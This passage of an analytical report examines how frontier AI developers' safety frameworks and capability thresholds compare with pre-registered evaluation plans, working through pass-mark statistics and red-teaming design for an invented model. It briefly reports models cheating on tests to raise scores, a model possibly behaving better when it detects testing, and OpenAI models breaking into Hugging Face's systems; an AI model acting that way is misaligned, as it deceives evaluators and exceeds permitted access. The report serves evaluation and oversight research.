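Independent tests of released models avoid some of these problems. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, has launched a public tracker with 17 benchmarks, on which models' results differ widely. In the figures that iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports, the share of test scenarios in which a model cheated to get a better score ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. A tracker like this can show that a developer has overstated its model's safety, but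 not whether the developer had already seen the problem and chosen not to disclose it.

Outside evaluators can also publish unfavourable results in a form that readers can't use. The Chinese institute CAICT tested models from several companies and found high risks, but it withheld the models' names from most of the results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

Singh and colleagues could count Meta's private versions only because Meta tested them on a website it didn't run, where members of the public voted. When a developer tests a model for dangerous abilities on its own computers, there is no such outside record. The checklist in *Evaluation Cards* includes an item on whether testers evaluated earlier versions of a model without reporting the results, but only the developer can answer it for tests run in private.

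## Do published capability thresholds already commit developers in advance?

Some developers publish a frontier safety framework, a policy that names dangerous capabilities and states what the developer will do if a model reaches them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI. These policies are dated, public, and written before the results exist, so they look a lot like registered plans.

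Many published capability thresholds are part of what Holden Karnofsky calls if-then commitments in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank. If a model has a certain capability, certain safeguards must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further development until they are.

In his main example, the developer first picks a "tripwire", which is a model's ability to advise a malicious person so well that they would have a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer may release a model with that ability only where a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice. It must also store the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) where terrorists are very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that can't do both shouldn't release the model or even keep it.

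Karnofsky adds that the commitment has to be "operationalized well". Nobody can measure "a substantial chance" directly, so someone has to choose a test that stands in for it, decide how much effort to put into eliciting the model's capabilities, and say which score counts. A registered plan consists mainly of these choices.

### What the three frameworks settle before testing

The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026 version, in effect since July), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025).

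| A registered plan would state | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test | No | Kinds of test only | Kinds of test only |
| The score that counts as crossing | A doubled pace of progress for AI research, no score for biology | None published, though staff use internal warning scores | None published, though staff use internal alert levels |
| The elicitation effort | No minimum | A general aim, no minimum | A general aim, no minimum |
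| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal safety group | An internal governance body |

All three name some kind of decision-maker, and in each case it is the company. On the first row, Anthropic acknowledges that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. It asks instead for a strong argument that the risk is low.

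Without threshold scores, readers have difficulty interpreting the results that developers do publish. In December 2025, Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that GPT-5 had scored 27% on a hacking exercise in August and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had scored 76% in November. The score had nearly tripled, but OpenAI had not published the score at which a model would count as "High", its second-highest risk level. OpenAI said it would plan as though every new model might reach that level, which is cautious and avoids the need for a pass mark.

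Anthropic's biology threshold has the same gap. Anthropic had expert teams use its November 2026 model, Claude Mythos 5.2, on difficult biology tasks. Graders estimated that reproducing the results without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5. No team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed the threshold for helping to create novel weapons. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the system card on his AI newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but asked what higher number would have changed it.

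A threshold like this resembles the economists' registrations that listed only "health outcomes". It requires Anthropic to discuss biological weapons in its reports, but it doesn't specify in advance which results would be cause for concern.

### Has the pace of AI progress doubled?

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research comes closest to having a pass mark. A model meets it if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Otherwise, Anthropic must "observe or expect double the rate of progress" in AI's overall capabilities, compared with both the pace it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help. Automation must also plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely.

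Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, for a ninefold gain overall. Doubling that rate would produce an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in one year.

This threshold is much more precise than "a substantial chance", yet people with detailed knowledge of the evidence still disagreed about whether Anthropic had reached it. The newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the dispute. Anthropic concluded in its August 2026 risk report that progress had sped up by a factor of less than 2. METR, which had access to an unredacted copy, calculated that the report's figures implied a factor of 1.97. In Anthropic's example, that would mean a gain of about 76-fold, compared with 81-fold at a factor of 2.

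METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they hadn't. METR also published a broader study of Anthropic's research, which estimated a speed-up of roughly 2, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3, as Mowshowitz recounts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. After reading that study alongside the policy, METR's Ajeya Cotra thought Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

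Anthropic's policy doesn't specify whether the best estimate has to exceed 2 or the range only has to include 2. It also doesn't specify how to divide the credit for a speed-up between AI and other causes, such as extra staff and computers. Anthropic was fairly confident that other causes explained the speed-up in 2025. Because the threshold covers what Anthropic "expects", it can depend on forecasts as well as measurements.

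On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in a filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, Anthropic judged that this model had not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the company's whole research effort. But Anthropic kept some of its forecasts confidential, so readers can't check the determination. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster.

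Anthropic had also changed the threshold twice that year. In April, it clarified that the threshold meant double the progress in capabilities, not double the productivity of its researchers. On 8 July, a week before the date that the August report covers, it specified that the threshold isn't met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if Anthropic estimates that progress would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic reasoned that such a trend might continue, whereas the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement.

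That distinction is sensible, but it also narrowed the threshold when Anthropic already had data on its own progress. In psychology, that would count as a deviation to report and justify. Anthropic reported and justified the change in the policy's changelog, and its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists the new threshold near the start of its contents.

Some people would prefer a purely numerical limit. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits based partly on how well a model predicts text, but he concedes that this measure doesn't map directly onto what a model can do.

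### From fixed tests to strong arguments

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, was much more like a registration. It relied on evaluations specified in advance, with approval from the company's board. It also set aside 1% of computing power for elicitation, required tests every three months, and called for a sixfold safety margin, so that a model would trigger a warning well before it became dangerous.

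After a year, Anthropic checked how well it had kept to this plan, and the findings are still on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). One round of tests was three days late. Staff had replaced the specified tests of autonomy with others they considered better. Some evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The tests in one area weren't designed to establish the sixfold margin, which Anthropic said nobody yet knew how to predict with confidence. Anthropic judged that none of this had made its models meaningfully less safe.

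In its review, Anthropic could find the weak elicitation and the substituted tests because the old policy had given it a specific plan to compare them with. It decided it needed better tracking, but also more flexibility. The October 2024 policy replaced the prespecified evaluations with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from the threshold. Anthropic's reasons were that fixed tests can miss new risks or set off false alarms, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one.

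Those are good reasons to keep tests out of a policy meant to last for years, but they don't rule out filing a separate plan for each model shortly before testing it.

Anthropic made two smaller revisions in 2025. In March, it dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level before building models that needed the current one. In May, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its stricter security standard had to stop. It argued that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger came from large numbers of people getting round its safeguards. Anthropic first applied the standard eight days after the May revision, when it released Claude Opus 4.

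### Dropping the pledge to pause

In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy removed its promise not to train or release models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic now commits to delaying a highly capable model in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own, but this commitment lapses once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, it will wait until its own measures are as good.

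Anthropic mainly argues that the danger depends on the whole industry. If careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do research on the most advanced models. The company now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks every developer should have to do.

Measurement had also become harder. Two weeks before the change, Anthropic had written that ruling out that a model had reached the company's threshold for AI research required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

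In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz accuses Anthropic of breaking promises that people had relied on for important decisions. He argues that the old safety levels existed to force Anthropic either to act when acting was difficult or to admit that it hadn't. Under the new policy, Anthropic promises to make a strong argument and judges for itself whether it has done so. He suspects that a company with enough at stake would always convince itself. Karnofsky, who has since joined Anthropic, believes the new version still pushes the company to work on safeguards. GovAI thinks that, on balance, being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company won't follow in practice.

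GovAI has a point about the pledge to pause, since a promise that a company would drop under pressure misleads anyone who trusts it. But competition doesn't justify leaving the pass mark undecided. A developer that won't promise to pause while its competitors continue could still state its tests and passing scores in advance, then explain publicly why it went ahead after a bad result.

Outside review makes it harder for Anthropic to accept its own arguments unchallenged. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated R&D was very low. Readers could learn this from METR, but the policy doesn't require Anthropic to stop when a reviewer disagrees.

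Anthropic can still pause voluntarily, and it has slowed down. Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA* reports a six-week delay in developing new models that will stay in place until January. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would extend the delay "if we are not satisfied" with its progress by then, an if-then commitment that barely specifies its condition.

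OpenAI has loosened its rules as well. Under its 2023 framework, it would release only models it rated "medium" or lower after adding safeguards, and would further develop only those it rated "high" or lower. The 2025 version replaced those ratings with a judgement on whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents this as a stronger requirement with clearer guidance for staff. The new framework also allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI publicly says it is doing so.

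The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework concentrates on risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. A critical commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called the "High" threshold for hacking vague and the "Critical" one extremely high. It also said it was very unclear how much assurance OpenAI would need that its safeguards against misuse worked.

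### OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra

OpenAI declared in 2026 that a model had reached the Critical level of hacking ability defined in its framework. A model reaches this level if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal.

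On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on internal tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached this level. The company paused work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. After more tests, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that Astra met the threshold, making it the first model the company had placed at this level.

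OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes measures that accompanied the rating, including a two-week pause in some training and a longer hold on the company's largest planned training run. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. These measures were partly a response to a separate incident in which OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, so the threshold doesn't fully explain them.

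OpenAI also acted before it was sure. A weak test rules out very little, so it no longer helps a developer that has to tighten security whenever it can't rule out a dangerous ability.

A published threshold can lead a developer to announce an unwelcome result and spend money responding to it. A developer that wanted to avoid the Critical label could probably have done so by interpreting words such as "many" and "well-protected" in its favor. But the label is also a sign to customers and investors that the model is exceptionally capable, and OpenAI hadn't published a score in advance that would have required it to apply the label. A single declared crossing can't show how OpenAI would treat a borderline result that nobody outside the company knew about.

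OpenAI also worked out much of its response after the warning. Its 2025 framework required it to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, but did not define those safeguards in advance. In the weeks after the warning, OpenAI defined stricter requirements and let the work that met them continue. In August, it said it would rewrite the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). By November, it had begun to require safety cases and was holding back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

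### What Europe and California require in advance

The law now requires some advance commitments from developers. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter must write a framework that divides each major risk into measurable tiers, including at least one that their models haven't reached. They must justify the tiers, describe the safeguards each tier would require, estimate when their models will reach the next one, and state who is responsible for managing the risk.

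If developers change the framework, they must record what they changed and why, and send the new version to the European Commission's AI Office within five business days. The public may get only a summary. Before releasing a model, developers must also give the AI Office a report with the test results and the conditions under which their case for releasing it would no longer hold.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish and follow a safety framework if their annual revenue is above $500 million. The framework must explain how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, apply safeguards, and use outside evaluators. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments. A developer that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification,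 so the explanation can come after the change.

Neither set of rules requires a developer to file the specific test, elicitation effort and pass mark before testing a given model. The European tiers come closer because they must be measurable, but a developer can still choose the measurement later.

SB 53 turns a company's own policy into a legal duty, which gives the company a reason to promise less. Anthropic keeps its detailed safety goals in a separate roadmap and describes them as public goals rather than "hard commitments". Mowshowitz wonders whether it did this to avoid breaking SB 53 or New York's similar RAISE Act. Anthropic's stated reason is that ambitious goals push its staff to do difficult work, and it has promised to report publicly on whether it meets them. A developer that names an exact test and score can break the law by missing them. It would be much harder to catch if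 it had promised only a "strong argument".

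## What should a pre-registered plan for a frontier AI evaluation contain?

A pre-registered plan has to supply the details of individual tests that frontier safety frameworks leave out. Three published proposals and a government institute's working practice suggest what the plan should contain. They differ on when testers file it and what testers may leave undecided.

| Source | When the testers file | What they fix | What stays open |
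|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | Before they get the model | Tasks, scoring, analysis, elicitation guidelines, expected headline claims | Final prompts and settings |
| Carro and colleagues | After planning, before collecting data | Goals, success criteria, methods, analysis | How the results should affect a release |
| *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* | Before the decision to deploy | Harm categories, detectable rates, sampling, decision criteria | Whether the plan has to come before the results |
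| *Evaluation Cards* | Before building the test, and again before running it | Task types and selection rules, then thresholds, decision rules and a reporting plan | Where to file it |

In 2024, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) described its plans as having four parts: the background, including how the ability being tested could lead to harm; the methods; guidelines for elicitation; and the form of the results, down to the headline statements that staff expect to make. Staff tune the final prompts and settings after they get the model. They tune on one set of tasks and test on another to keep the tuning from inflating the scores. But if the guidelines set no minimum effort, staff can still stop tuning too early. AISI also wanted to define in advance which results would put a model over a threshold, but called this a longer-term ambition.

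PREP-Eval, the protocol by Carro and colleagues, has six phases: goals, design, project plan, data collection, analysis, and conclusions. At step 3.2, the end of planning, evaluators submit everything they have written so far, except sensitive details, to a time-stamped repository. Carro and colleagues suggest inviting comments on the plan at this step. If a reviewer can insist on even a small change, registering a study that has already taken place becomes risky, because the finished study won't match the revised plan. The final report follows at step 6.4.

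The protocol doesn't cover in detail how to turn results into a decision about release. Carro and colleagues also say that it is poorly suited to very short timelines and may not cover everything a large developer must do for a frontier model. But AISI pre-registers largely because its timelines are short, and a developer could also write its plans early, since it knows its own release schedule.

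In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Bandana Kaur asks for registration "before deployment decisions are made". Read literally, this would let a developer file a plan after seeing the results, as long as it hadn't yet decided whether to release the model. Kaur also wants independent bodies to keep some test questions secret, and outsiders to assess whether a test's design is good enough to support the claim. The paper's statistics are more useful for writing a plan than its one sentence on registration.

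*Evaluation Cards* draws its checklist from 52 papers on evaluation practice and asks for two registrations. Before building the test, the testers register what it will measure, what types of task it will use and how they will select them. Before running it, they register their thresholds and decision rules, the scores they expect, and the breakdowns and comparisons they will report. The first registration matters because people who try out a test on their own model while building it can quietly drop awkward tasks before they have registered any plan.

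### A registration for an invented model

Suppose Larkfield, an invented developer, wants to release a model called Wren 4. The model knows a lot about virology, and Larkfield has added safeguards to stop it from helping people grow dangerous viruses. A full registration for a test of those safeguards might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | With its release safeguards on, Wren 4 gives usable help in fewer than 1% of attempts. An attempt combines one request from the filed pool with one attack method from the filed list. |
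| Model version | The build of 1 March, with its release instructions and filters. Larkfield may change the page layout and prices. If it changes the weights, instructions or filters, it must test again before release. |
| Tasks | A sealed pool of 2,000 requests written by ten virologists. |
| Elicitation budget | Four testers spend at least 80 hours each developing 20 attack methods on practice requests from outside the pool. They file the methods, sealed, before the first scored attempt. |
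| Check on the test | The same methods must get usable help from Wren 3, whose safeguards outsiders have already broken, in at least 25 of 50 attempts. Otherwise the test is void. |
| Attempts | 473, each with a different request and up to ten messages. Public lottery numbers, drawn after the testers file their methods, determine the requests and the method for each. |
| Scoring | Two outside virologists mark each conversation separately against a sealed guide. If either marks the help as usable, the attempt is a failure. Refusals are passes. Testers repeat a crashed attempt once, and a second crash is a failure. |
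| Threshold | At most 1 failure. |
| Action on 0 or 1 failures | Larkfield may make the claim and release the model. |
| Action on 2 to 9 failures | Larkfield makes no claim about the 1% rate. It changes the safeguards and passes a newly registered test before release. |
| Action on 10 or more failures | As for 2 to 9, and Larkfield also reports that the rate appears to be above 1% and informs the government's AI institute within a day. |
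| Stopping rule | Testers complete all 473 attempts, even after a second failure, and add none. |
| Reporting date | 30 April or the release date, whichever is earlier, whatever the result and even if Larkfield cancels the model. |
| Deviation log | Staff record any change within two days, with the reason and whether anyone had seen results. The report gives the result with and without the change where possible. |

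The model version can be hard to specify, because a developer that writes its plan early may not have a finished model to name. Thomas and colleagues registered a rule for choosing models instead. They would test mid-tier conversational models from four companies, released after the filing date and available on a particular website, but not "mini", "lite" or other special-purpose versions. AISI has considered doing most of its testing on an earlier "proxy" that is similar enough to the final model, though it calls the definition of "similar" an open question. Larkfield's rule avoids that question by requiring a new test after any substantial change. This could be expensive, since developers often keep adjusting a model until shortly before its release.

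The elicitation entry closes the gap that AISI leaves. Testers can't write good attack prompts before they have the model, but they can file them after tuning and before the scored attempts begin. After filing, they can't replace a method that turns out to work too well. Requiring a minimum number of hours makes weak elicitation less likely but doesn't guarantee that the testers are skilled.

The check on Wren 3 is meant to catch weak testers and markers who miss dangerous answers. Kaur calls such a model a positive control and thinks a result of no failures can't be interpreted without one. According to Kaur, developers routinely build these models, but almost none report how often their tests succeed against them. However, if Wren 4 can tell that it is being tested and behaves better as a result, success against Wren 3 will make the test look more sensitive than it is.

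The lottery numbers stop Larkfield from picking the 473 easiest requests in the pool. Larkfield could still fill the pool with easy requests, so someone who can judge difficulty needs to read the pool.

The claim covers only the filed requests and attack methods. Kaur points out that a clean test puts no upper limit on the rate of harm from requests unlike those tested, unless the developer can show that the two kinds of request are connected. That is hard to show. Kaur found that two popular sets of harmful prompts looked little like the questions people usually ask chatbots, but knew of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

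### Working out the pass mark

Larkfield wants to say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, so it needs a test that a model with a failure rate of exactly 1% would pass no more than 5% of the time.

If the attempts are independent, a model that fails 1% of the time gets through n attempts without a failure with probability 0.99ⁿ. That is 5.004% for 298 attempts and 4.95% for 299. So if no failures are allowed, Larkfield needs 299 attempts to bring the probability below 5%.

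If Larkfield allows one failure, the model can pass in two ways, with no failures or with exactly one. The probability is:

0.99ⁿ + n × 0.01 × 0.99ⁿ⁻¹

This comes to 5.02% for 472 attempts and 4.98% for 473, so Larkfield needs 473. The same method gives 628 attempts if Larkfield allows two failures.

All three tests support the same claim, but they treat good models differently.

| Failures allowed | Attempts needed | A 1% model passes | A 0.5% model passes | A 0.1% model passes |
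|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 5% | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 5% | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 5% | 39% | 97% |

With 299 attempts, a model that fails once in a thousand attempts would still miss the pass mark about a quarter of the time. With 473 attempts, that drops to 8%, which is why Larkfield might pay for the extra attempts. A model with a true failure rate of 0.5% usually misses the pass mark in each of the three tests, even though the claim is true of it. A developer that expects a rate close to 1% should plan a much larger test or make a weaker claim.

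Larkfield has to choose one row before it starts. Suppose its staff instead run 299 attempts and stop if there are no failures. If there are any, they continue to 473 attempts and stop if there has been only one failure. Otherwise they continue to 628 and accept up to two. Each pass mark is valid on its own, but a model that fails 1% of the time has three chances to pass, and does so about 9% of the time. That is nearly twice the error rate Larkfield would claim, even if it reported every attempt.

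A plan can still allow testers to stop early if they calculate the error rate for the whole procedure and register the stopping rule. AISI has released a tool, optstop, that continues an evaluation where uncertainty is high and stops it where estimates are precise or stable enough. A developer using a similar tool would need to register the settings, because otherwise it could adjust them until the test stopped at a favorable result.

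The registration's ten-failure threshold comes from a similar calculation. A model with a 1% failure rate would fail ten or more times in 473 attempts only about 2% of the time, so ten failures would be good evidence that the rate is above 1%. Two to nine failures would leave it unclear whether the rate is above or below 1%. If the registration didn't cover this range, a developer with four failures could be tempted to announce that it had found no significant evidence of a problem.

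The number of attempts required depends heavily on the claim. Kaur calculates that holding the chance of a wrong pass below 5% takes 2,995 clean attempts if the rate of concern is 1 in 1,000, and 29,956 if it is 1 in 10,000. Even 1 in 10,000 might be too high for some catastrophic harms. In such cases, Kaur advises stating that clean results can't certify the model and relying on other evidence. A developer comparing two versions would need about 3,679 attempts on each to have an 80% chance of detecting that new safeguards had cut a failure rate from 1% to 0.5%.

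The 95% figure is a convention, and a developer or regulator could choose a stricter standard. Kaur bases the standard on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If an unsafe release would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the safer and less safe possibilities start out equally likely, the evidence must favour the safer one by at least 100 to 1. It takes 915 attempts without a failure to favour a failure rate of 0.5% over 1% that strongly. The 299 failure-free attempts that meet the usual standard favour the lower rate by only about 4.5 to 1.

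### Several attempts at the same request

These figures assume 473 different requests. Writing a new request costs more than repeating an old one, so a developer might prefer to make 11 attempts at each of 43 requests. That also gives 473 attempts, but it is a much weaker test.

In the extreme case, every attempt at the same request gives the same result, so Larkfield has effectively run only 43 independent tests. If the model fails on 1% of requests, there is a 65% chance that it fails on none of the 43 requests tested.

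Usually the repeats would partly agree. Statisticians measure this with an intra-cluster correlation, which is 0 if attempts at the same request are no more alike than attempts at different ones, and 1 if they always agree. The table shows how often a model with an overall failure rate of 1% would meet Larkfield's pass mark of one failure, using the beta-binomial model that Kaur recommends for such data.

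| Correlation between attempts at the same request | A 1% model passes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 13% |
| 0.5 | 39% |
| 1 | 65% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 more than doubles the chance of a wrong pass. Kaur also gives a quick approximation, which divides the number of attempts by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of attempts per request and ρ is the correlation. With 11 attempts per request and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 2, so the 473 attempts are worth about 237 independent ones. Larkfield can avoid this problem by using each request once. Otherwise, it would need roughly 86 requests with 11 attempts each, or 946 attempts, and it would have to know the correlation beforehand, perhaps from the practice requests.

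Repeats are still useful for measuring how reliably a model refuses a given request, but the plan should state whether the testers are counting prompts or responses. Kaur's example is the document Anthropic published with its Claude 2 model in 2023. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that the model had given a response more harmful than a standard refusal in four cases. These four cases are prompts, and for one of them the problem appeared in about half of the responses. The share of all 1,640 responses that were harmful could therefore be anything from about 0.3% to 1.1%, so a reader can't tell whether it was below 1%. Kaur looked at nine such documents from leading developers and found only one result that gave both an exact number of harmful outcomes and an exact total.

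### Filing hazardous content as a hash

Larkfield can't publish its 2,000 requests because they could help attackers or end up in a later model's training data. It can instead file a cryptographic hash of the requests, which will let it prove afterwards that it didn't change them.

A hash is a code that a program computes from a file. SHA-256, the usual method, produces a code of 64 characters however long the file is. If someone changes a single comma, the code comes out completely different. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from the code to the file, or to make a second file with the same code. Larkfield would use it like this:

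1. Staff put the requests and the marking guide in one file and add a long string of random characters. Without that string, an outsider could test guesses about a short or predictable file by hashing them.
2. They compute the hash and file it with the public part of the plan, before testing starts.
3. After the test, they give the file to a cleared reader, such as an expert at a government institute.
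4. The reader computes the hash again. If it matches the filed one, the reader confirms in public that the file is the original, and can then compare the test with it.

Researchers already seal plans in this way for less dangerous studies. *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM builds from it?* (2026) prints the hash of its plan and the commands for checking it. The plan includes a statement that it contains no results, which was true when the researchers sealed it. They later published the plan unchanged next to the results, because correcting the statement would have changed the hash, and warned readers that the statement was outdated.

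A matching hash shows that the file has not changed since someone hashed it but, as *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) notes, "it does not prove when" that happened. Larkfield could run the test, write a plan that fits the result, hash the plan and claim to have hashed it a month earlier.

The date on a plan has to come from a source outside the researchers' control. *LuthorSQL* (2026), a study of a model that writes database queries, kept its plans in private files and hashed each one, but the dates come from the researchers' own records. For one experiment, the plan and the results both first appear in those records at 21:45 on the same evening. The researchers disclose this and say they will use an external registry in future. *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026) relied on the dates in Git, a program that tracks changes to files.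 But Git normally takes the date from the user's own computer, and the user can set it to anything. The researchers had also written a program to block publication of any result without an earlier plan, but they never connected it.

In the study of theories and programs, the researchers sent the hash to outside timestamping services before the random assignment in their experiment existed. Readers can therefore check the date against records that the researchers don't control. Larkfield's lottery numbers would serve the same purpose as the random assignment, because a plan with an outside date earlier than the draw can't have been written to suit the selected requests.

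Even a dated hash doesn't show that the developer filed only one plan. A developer could file hashes of two plans, one with a pass mark of 1 and the other with a pass mark of 5, then reveal whichever suited the result. To prevent this, readers need a list of every hash the developer has filed and an explanation of each. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) lists five locked plans for tests set in three imaginary worlds. Because all the plans are listed, readers can see that for two of the worlds the researchers ran one round, added a paragraph to the prompt, ran another, and took their headline results from the later round.

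A hash also can't show that the requests are difficult, that the testers used them, or that Larkfield hadn't already tried them on the model in private. The cleared reader can read the file to judge how difficult the requests are, but needs the test logs to check whether the testers used them. Private trials may not appear in the file or the logs.

### Open-ended red-teaming

Red-teaming means attacking a model to find out how it fails, and much of it is improvised. AISI distinguishes scenario-based from goal-based probing. In the first, experts work through set steps, such as those of a particular crime. In the second, they start from an aim like "make a lot of money" and see how far the model gets. Testers can register a scenario's steps much like any other task, but they can't list the prompts for goal-based probing in advance, because each depends on the model's previous answer.

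Evaluators can still register what they are looking for and how broadly they will search. Carro and colleagues show why breadth matters by retrospectively applying PREP-Eval to a 2023 exercise by Casper and colleagues, which used software to find prompts that made OpenAI's GPT-3 state obvious falsehoods. About 30% of GPT-3's completions of ordinary prompts were false, and Carro and colleagues set the target at more than 70%. The software's prompts reached 74%, but nearly all of them were about American politicians and Russia. Carro and colleagues had included diversity among the success criteria without a way to measure it, so they couldn't say clearly whether the exercise had succeeded. The 74% also came from only 100 prompts, so its margin of error is about nine points either way.

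For Wren 4, a red-teaming entry could fix the following:

- Scope. Any usable help with growing, altering or releasing a dangerous virus counts. At least a quarter of the time must go to each of these three topics.
- People and hours. Six virologists with no stake in Larkfield work separately for 40 hours each, and the report gives the hours they actually worked.
- Records. Software saves every conversation, and nobody on the project can delete one.
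- Reporting rule. A panel reviews every suspected success. The report gives the number the experts submitted, the number the panel confirmed, how serious each was, and how long it took to find.
- Action. One confirmed serious success blocks the release until Larkfield has fixed the problem and an expert has spent another 40 hours trying to get round the fix.

The six experts work separately so that each one counts as an independent trial. According to Kaur, an expert who sends 100 prompts, adapting each to the last answer, has run one trial, because the prompts aren't independent. The Wren 4 exercise therefore consists of six trials, however many messages the experts send. If none of the six succeeds, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of such experts who would succeed is 39%.

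Red-teaming can provide strong evidence if it succeeds much more often against dangerous models than against acceptable ones. In Kaur's illustration, a skilled campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, so a campaign that finds nothing is nine times as likely with an acceptable model as with a dangerous one. If the rate for acceptable models were 85% instead, even five failed campaigns would be only about 7.6 times as likely with an acceptable model. These rates are invented, and a developer would have to estimate its own by having the same experts test models whose safeguards are known to be weak or strong.

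The plan should also specify what Larkfield may say if nobody finds anything. Larkfield could report that six virologists each spent 40 hours and got no usable help, and give the 39% limit.

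## What has happened when AI evaluations were pre-registered?

Four AI studies published in 2026 had registered plans. None was a developer's test of its own unreleased model. Two bear directly on safety. One measured how models behave, and the other measured how much they help beginners in a biology laboratory. The remaining two are about using models as measuring tools and how small models learn, but they also show a lot about how well registered plans work.

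### Six models and a two-point margin

Gringras studied whether models become less safe when developers wrap them in software that checks their answers or splits up their tasks. Before collecting data, Gringras filed a plan with four hypotheses, the scoring rules, the main statistical method, and a two-point margin within which two set-ups would count as equivalent.

Six models each answered 2,617 questions about social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and when to refuse a request. They answered each question in four ways, which produced 62,808 answers. Gringras analysed 60,112 of them.

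| Set-up | Safe answers | Change in percentage points | Verdict under the registered margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 75.9% | | |
| Loop with simple tools, such as a calculator | 75.1% | −0.8 | Equivalent |
| Second copy of the model criticises the answer | 75.0% | −0.8 | Equivalent |
| Software splits the question and merges the answers | 68.6% | −7.3 | Worse |

The two small drops were statistically significant, so without a margin set in advance, Gringras could have reported either a real decline or no meaningful difference. The size of the margin also mattered, because the plausible range for the critic set-up, 0.28 to 1.37 points worse, fits within a two-point margin but not a one-point margin. Readers can trust the word "equivalent" more because Gringras set the margin first, but the word applies only to the average. On individual benchmarks, only 4 of the 12 comparisons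 met the margin.

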